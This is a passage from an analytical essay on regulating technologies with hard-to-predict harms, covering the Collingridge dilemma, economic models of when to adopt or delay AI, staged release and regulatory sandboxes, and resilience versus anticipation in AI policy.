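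However, restrictions can be hard to reverse. Companies that have paid to comply with a rule may defend it because it keeps out new competitors. A regulator may resist giving up its powers. When a country stops building something, its engineers retire or find other work, and it may take decades to train new ones. Repeal also cannot undo the harm a law did while it was in force. If a restriction delays by five years a treatment that would have saved 10,000 people a year, 50,000 people die who would have been saved.

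The possible harms of using a technology and of restricting it deserve equal weight unless the permanent losses on one side are much larger or much more likely than those on the other. Extinction would be a larger loss than almost any loss that delay could cause, because it would end every life and every later chance to choose differently. Applicants wrongly rejected by a hiring tool may lose years of earnings, but if a government bans such tools, applicants whom a better one would have helped may lose just as much. Unpredictability alone gives no reason to favour either group.

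## Deploying in steps when harms are learned late

Governments and developers can usually release a system to a few users, watch what happens, and then expand or stop, instead of choosing once and for all between release and a ban. This works only if harm becomes visible while somebody can still act on it. For example, the harm from leaded petrol was beyond dispute only after a whole industry had come to depend on the fuel.

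### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but do not know enough about its effects to justify changing it. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) quotes his conclusion that once the effects are apparent, "control has become costly and slow". This happens because people arrange their lives and businesses around the technology. A town that had doubts about cars in 1910 could have limited them easily, but by 1960 many of its residents could not get to work without one.

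*If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) points out that Collingridge did not think the dilemma was insurmountable. Since people cannot foresee all their mistakes, he wanted them to prefer decisions they can correct. According to Genus and Stirling, he looked for decisions that keep other options available, can be remedied cheaply, and let people discover a mistake quickly, before it does much harm.

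Large projects often lack these qualities. Collingridge's warning signs were long construction times, large units, heavy capital spending and dependence on specialised infrastructure. He found them in nuclear power, high-rise housing, big irrigation schemes and the American space shuttle. A country that plans to build fifty small power stations can abandon a bad design after the first two, which it can't do if it builds one enormous station. It may have to pay more for electricity from small stations in exchange for being able to correct mistakes.

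Forecasts can hide the need for correction. Collingridge described energy planners who expect demand to grow and build large power stations just in case. Consumers then use the extra supply, which seems to confirm the forecast, much like Merton's self-fulfilling prophecy. People can also learn of harms late because a few experts dominate a field. Genus and Stirling give the example of the leading authority on lead in the 1930s, whose findings resulted in a mistaken limit for safe exposure.

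They also criticise Collingridge. He wanted the people whom a technology affects to have a say, but he did not explain how to identify them in advance or how they could gain real influence.

The dilemma is more severe for some technologies than for others. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, reviews about forty years of environmental and safety regulation. Regulators often succeeded when a technology was new but caused harm in a familiar way. For example, a new type of engine may emit pollutants chemists already understand. Regulators also did well with civil aviation, where accidents are hard to predict but a few competent organisations can build in several layers of protection.

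They had more trouble when the harm depended on how people responded, as with smartphones and teenagers' social lives, or when a single name covered many technologies. The article puts AI in this last group. Its cases are illustrations rather than a systematic sample, but the distinction is useful. A lender's software may discriminate in ways that regulators have known about for decades, so they can test it without waiting for new evidence. They have much less evidence about how AI companions will affect friendship.

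### What waiting is worth

A simple example shows when caution is the better choice. Suppose a government is deciding whether to allow a system that would be used for two periods. The system yields a benefit of 10 in each period, but there is a 20% chance that it proves harmful and causes a harm of 60 in period two instead of the benefit. The table gives the average result of each choice, without discounting the future.

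| Choice | Period one | Period two | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy irreversibly | 10 | (0.8 × 10) − (0.2 × 60) = −4 | 6 |
| Wait, learn, and deploy only if safe | 0 | 0.8 × 10 = 8 | 8 |
| Deploy, learn, and withdraw if harmful | 10 | 0.8 × 10 = 8 | 18 |
| Wait and learn nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Waiting is worth 2 more than deploying irreversibly if the government learns in the meantime whether the system is safe. If it learns nothing, it faces the same 20% risk in period two with only one period of benefit left. Deploying then would be worth −4, so the government never deploys and gets nothing. Being able to withdraw the system raises the value of deploying from 6 to 18, and this difference of 12 is the option value of withdrawal.

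When deployment is worthwhile on average, as it is here, caution helps only if it produces knowledge or keeps the deployment reversible. If the chance of harm were 30%, irreversible deployment would have an expected value of −1, and the government should refuse it even if it learned nothing by refusing.

The ranking depends on the numbers. If the chance of harm were 10%, irreversible deployment would be worth 13 and waiting to learn only 9. Deploying with the power to withdraw would still be worth 10, more than waiting, even if withdrawing a harmful system caused a loss of 40.

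Late discovery is a more serious problem. If the government discovers the harm in time for only half of the harmful systems, the value of deploying with the power to withdraw falls from 18 to 12. Discovering the harm doesn't help if the government cannot withdraw the system, and the value is then 6 again.

### When time reveals the harm

Economists have built fuller models of this choice. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model an economy with many sectors, each of which can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, which they call a disaster. After a disaster, some of the sectors that have switched cannot switch back.

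Society learns by waiting. Each year without a disaster makes it less likely that one is coming. If the initial probability is 20%, and a disaster that is coming arrives after 20 years on average, the probability falls to about 8% after 20 quiet years and 3% after 40. A sector should switch when

gain from switching now > μ × λ × η × L

where μ is the current probability that a disaster is coming, λ is the yearly rate at which it would arrive, η is the chance that the sector could not switch back, and L is the loss from being stuck with the harmful technology from then on. With λ at 5% and η at one-half, the product μλη starts at 0.5%. The gain in the first year would therefore have to exceed 0.5% of L, which is a demanding condition because L adds up losses over all later years.

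The best policy is to adopt a new technology gradually, starting with the sectors where misuse would do the least damage. In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. If the new technology improves 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one, full adoption takes about 40 years, and no sector should switch for roughly the first 18.

If the new technology improves 1.8 points faster, full adoption takes longer, almost 60 years. Acemoglu and Lensman attribute this partly to their assumption that a more capable technology does more damage when people misuse it. Faster growth also makes the distant future more valuable, so a short delay matters less. In sectors where the damage would be smaller than the technology's output, faster improvement instead justifies faster adoption.

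In this model, private firms adopt the technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. A social media company might profit from AI-generated disinformation while voters bear the harm. A tax on each sector's use could correct this if the government knew the damages. A simpler rule would let low-damage sectors choose freely and make the others wait until the technology had a safer record.

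The figures of 40 and 60 years are too uncertain to treat as recommendations. Acemoglu and Lensman got the 20% by doubling a survey estimate of existential risk from AI, to allow for lesser misuses, and they stress that the true values are very uncertain. They also assume that society learns equally fast whether every sector uses the technology or none does. They defend this simplification by arguing that people can recognise many misuses without widespread adoption. That is reasonable for a question such as whether a model can help criminals write malicious software, but much less so for how schools will change when every pupil has a model.

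### When only use reveals the harm

In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) changes this assumption. He was responding partly to a 2023 open letter whose signatories called on AI laboratories to pause training their most powerful systems for at least six months and use the time to develop shared safety rules. Gans asks what happens if the harm shows up only in real use, so that a pause cannot reveal it.

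In his model, a harmful system does damage from the first period. Suppose a system brings benefits of 10 a period, but there is a 20% chance that it also does damage of 60 a period. Each period of use then loses 2 on average, so a government that could learn nothing should refuse the system. But if using it everywhere for one period reveals whether it is harmful, and the government can then withdraw it, the expected loss of 2 in the first period is followed by an expected gain of 8 in the second. The total is 6, so the initial loss is worth accepting in order to learn. With these numbers, this holds until the chance of harm reaches about 29%.

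The next table shows how the chance to learn changes the best level of adoption in the first period, compared with when no learning is possible. An optimist here is someone who would adopt the system even without learning more, and a pessimist is someone who would not.

| How people learn | Reversible adoption | Irreversible adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Only through use | Faster | Slower for optimists, often faster for pessimists |
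| Through time or laboratory tests | No change | Slower for optimists, no change for pessimists |

Acemoglu and Lensman's argument for delay belongs in the bottom right of the table. Gans accepts it there, so the disagreement is largely about facts: whether people can discover a particular harm without using the system, and whether they can later give the system up. The answers can differ between two harms of the same product. Researchers can measure in a laboratory how often a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, but not whether patients will stop seeing their doctors.

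A small trial seems to combine the advantages of both approaches. In the earlier example, harm arrives only in period two. Suppose people can discover it only by using the system, and nobody can withdraw the system from those who already have it. If a trial with a tenth of users reveals everything, it is worth 7.8. The trial yields 1 in period one, full release yields 8 on average in period two, and the risk to the trial's users subtracts 1.2. This is almost as good as learning without putting users at risk, and better than releasing the system to everyone at once.

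Gans is less optimistic about small trials. He assumes that the chance of discovering a harm equals the share of people or sectors using the system, so a trial with a tenth of users would miss nine out of ten harmful systems. After an uneventful trial, the chance of harm would still be 18%, and expanding would not be worth the risk. The value of a trial therefore depends on whether the harm appears at a small scale.

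Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, combine the two kinds of learning. They recommend an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how far a developer may scale up a technology by each date, which the regulator revises as evidence comes in. They prove that this cap gives society the best guaranteed result across everything the developer might know and a broad class of preferences, even though the regulator may not know what the developer has learned privately or how much it stands to gain. A developer with private reasons for caution can stay below the cap, which leaves society at least as well off.

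They also show that, among the rules with this guarantee, the speed limit is the only one the regulator would never have a reason to abandon later. This matters because companies may ignore a rule they expect the government to drop. But the proof establishes only the form the rule should take. To set the cap, the regulator still has to estimate the benefits and harms, which is hard under deep uncertainty. Like the other two models, this one is derived from assumptions, and no government has tested it.

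### Asking researchers to anticipate

A system is easiest to change before anyone has built it. In 2020 NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, began requiring authors to describe the possible effects of their work on society, including harmful ones. It later replaced these impact statements with a checklist.

*That's important, but* (Do, Pang and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier analyses which found that the statements' authors rarely said who should prevent the harms they described. When they did, they usually called for someone to act without accepting responsibility themselves.

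Do and colleagues interviewed 20 computer scientists, nine of whom worked mainly in AI or related fields, at ten North American universities. All 20 said that researchers should consider unintended consequences, and 18 had already experienced some from their own work. Yet none tried to anticipate them as a regular part of their research. Ten said they did not spend enough time on it, and four said they spent none.

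They gave several reasons. They had no established method, and stopping to think about society slowed publication. Junior researchers relied on their supervisors, while some professors assumed students had learned about ethics in class. Others thought good intentions made harm unlikely, or that their prototypes were too far from public use to matter. One participant had made that last assumption about a demonstration system, then spent nights fixing it after many people began trying to make it misbehave.

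Some researchers also relied on university ethics boards, which in the United States protect the people who take part in a study. Federal rules bar these boards from considering a study's wider effects on society. A study could therefore pass review without anyone asking what the finished technology might do.

These reasons closely match two causes on Merton's list, ignorance and an overriding interest in immediate results. They suggest that people could foresee more than they do. But 20 interviews with people chosen for variety cannot show how common the problem is. The interviews also cannot show that better anticipation would work, because nobody in the sample practised it systematically.

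The evidence for impact statements is weak too. Several participants called them superficial or a formality. One said that authors think about consequences only when they write up a study, after making most of the choices. Participants were more positive about working with people from different backgrounds. An accessibility researcher had learned a lot from a colleague with a disability. Ofqual's consultation also supports asking outsiders, since teachers foresaw the harm of undeserved low grades, but it shows that asking is useless if the people in charge do not act on the answers.

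### Testing and staged release

Companies can also hold back a finished system or release it in stages. When OpenAI announced its language model GPT-2 in February 2019, it withheld the full version because it was concerned about misuse. It released progressively larger versions during the year and the full model in November.

This shows that a developer can delay a release, but not how much harm the delay prevented, because nobody can observe what would have happened if OpenAI had published the full model at once. A delay gives a developer time for more tests, but these measure the model's behaviour, not society's response to it. A model could pass every test and still lead thousands of employers to reject the same applicants.

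Gans argues more generally that laboratory tests can reveal direct effects but not the effects that emerge once everyone has adjusted. Tests work well for many drugs and building materials because a patient's body or a steel beam behaves much the same in the trial as it does later. A new recommendation algorithm might look harmless in a short test but change what people post once they learn what it rewards. Tan, Taeihagh and Baxter (2022), in *The Risks of Machine Learning Systems*, add that accuracy scores do not measure the consequences of an error. For example, a face-recognition system's score does not show what happens to an innocent person arrested because of a false match.

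Releasing a system in stages can reveal some of its social effects, but which ones depends on who gets it first, because people influence one another. If a company gives an essay-writing tool to 10,000 pupils scattered across a country, their teachers will probably carry on as before. If it gives the tool to every pupil in a few towns, teachers may change their assignments and pupils may change how they study. Even this second trial will miss effects that require national adoption, such as a change in how much employers value a school certificate.

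The European Union's AI Act requires every member state to have a regulatory sandbox, a supervised setting in which companies can try out AI systems. It also sets rules for testing in real-world conditions. *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (2025) notes that sandboxes have had some success in financial regulation. This is encouraging but indirect evidence for their use with AI. The paper also warns that regulators in different countries will find it hard to coordinate what they learn.

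Deploying in steps helps only if somebody can stop between them. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall copies that other people have downloaded. Habits can also be hard to reverse. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that schools might be unable to give up language models even after discovering that the models harm learning. Some of the programmers in METR's trial were already unwilling to work without AI.

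Institutions also need a way to turn a complaint into a decision. *Who Can Change Course?* (2026), a review of research on how institutions learn about AI, proposes several requirements for this. People need somewhere to record evidence of harm and access to an official with authority over the system. That official must give reasons that others can review, and must have the practical power to change the system, move to another supplier or return to an older method. A hospital with no alternative supplier and no staff who can work without the software, for example, lacks the practical power to withdraw it. An advisory panel does not meet the requirements if its findings never reach the people who control the contract. The proposed requirements make Collingridge's general advice specific enough for an auditor to check.

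### Recovering from harm

Another strategy puts less effort into preventing specific harms and more into recovering from whatever happens. In *Anticipation versus Resilience*, the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky called prevention "anticipation" and the ability to recover "resilience". For example, banning a drug because it might be dangerous is anticipation, while maintaining an industry that can develop new drugs for new diseases is resilience. He thought resilience was usually better, because anticipation works only when people know what will go wrong, when, how and how badly, and then act correctly on that knowledge.

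If social effects are as hard to predict as the argument from complexity implies, those conditions will seldom hold. Wildavsky therefore reaches nearly the opposite conclusion to people who see unpredictability as a reason to restrict new technology. In his view, dealing with setbacks also teaches people how to recover, so a society that avoids every risk may become less safe. He does accept in *Searching for Safety* that society should sometimes prevent large-scale harm.

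Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan apply similar reasoning to AI in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight Institute, 2025). They recommend resilience as the main approach to catastrophic risks and want governments to make reducing uncertainty a major goal. They argue that drastic measures based on the fear of an uncontrollable superintelligence would make things worse. In his slides on *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan describes a transformation that takes decades and advises policymakers to improve resilience and promote the spread of AI.

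AI capabilities have since grown faster than most forecasters expected, while the effects on total employment have so far been small. That is compatible with Kapoor and Narayanan's view that social change comes slowly, though a few years cannot confirm a forecast about decades. A bigger difficulty is that they describe what they consider the median outcome and give no probabilities. Precautions against a severe outcome can be justified even if the median outcome is mild, just as homeowners have reason to keep fire insurance even though a typical year brings no fire.

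Their policies may be sensible even if their forecast is wrong. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, rejects their view of AI as just another tool but says that their policy conclusions may be correct, because slowing its own defences would be too dangerous for a country facing unusually powerful attackers. Under deep uncertainty, agreement between people with such different expectations supports a policy because it shows that the policy does not depend on either side's forecast.

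Better defences can also change when it makes sense to deploy. If they halve the harm in the earlier example from 60 to 30, irreversible deployment is worth 12 instead of 6, which makes it better than waiting to learn. Gans mentions spending on computer security, tools against misinformation, and support for people who lose their jobs. These measures also help against harms from other sources, so the money is not wasted if the feared AI harm never comes.

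The five-second halt that ended the flash crash is good evidence for resilience, although the halt had to be planned in advance. But it dealt with a harm that was visible within minutes. Lead from petrol accumulated for decades, and the slow response left millions of people exposed. A society may also recover while the people who were harmed do not, as when a worker loses the best years of a career, and no society could recover from extinction.

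### Laws for rare disasters

In *Algorithmic Black Swans* (2024), the legal scholar Noam Kolt proposes ways for regulators to prepare for rare, severe harms from AI. Taleb uses "black swan" to mean an extreme event that people fail to predict but find easy to explain afterwards. Kolt argues that companies have too little reason to prevent such events, because they are racing competitors and most of the harm would fall on others.

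He offers five principles. Regulators should try to anticipate large-scale harms as well as immediate ones. They should use several different kinds of rules, choose rules that can cope with rapid growth in AI use, and keep trying new ones. When they compare costs and benefits, they should give extra weight to the worst outcomes.

Using different kinds of rules as safeguards makes it less likely that they all fail at once. If three safeguards each fail in 10% of cases and their failures are independent, all three fail together in only 1 of every 1,000 cases. If they share a weakness, such as relying on the same test, all three could fail together in as many as 100 of every 1,000. Regulators therefore gain little from adding a third safeguard that repeats the first.

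Kolt draws on public health, finance and climate policy, where governments already prepare for rare disasters. He surveyed proposed AI laws and found that they did too little to address general-purpose systems and damage to institutions. The EU's final AI Act covers the most advanced general-purpose models, so that criticism is partly out of date. He has no evidence that his principles reduce catastrophic risk from AI, and such evidence would be hard to get.

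Suppose a kind of disaster has a 1% chance of happening each year, and a new law removes the risk completely. Ten years without a disaster would not show that the law had worked, because there was about a 90% chance of that happening without the law. Regulators can experiment with the parts of a law that produce frequent results. They can find out within months whether companies report minor incidents, or whether an operator can shut down a system within an hour during a drill. These measurements show whether the safeguards function, but not how much they reduce the chance of a disaster.
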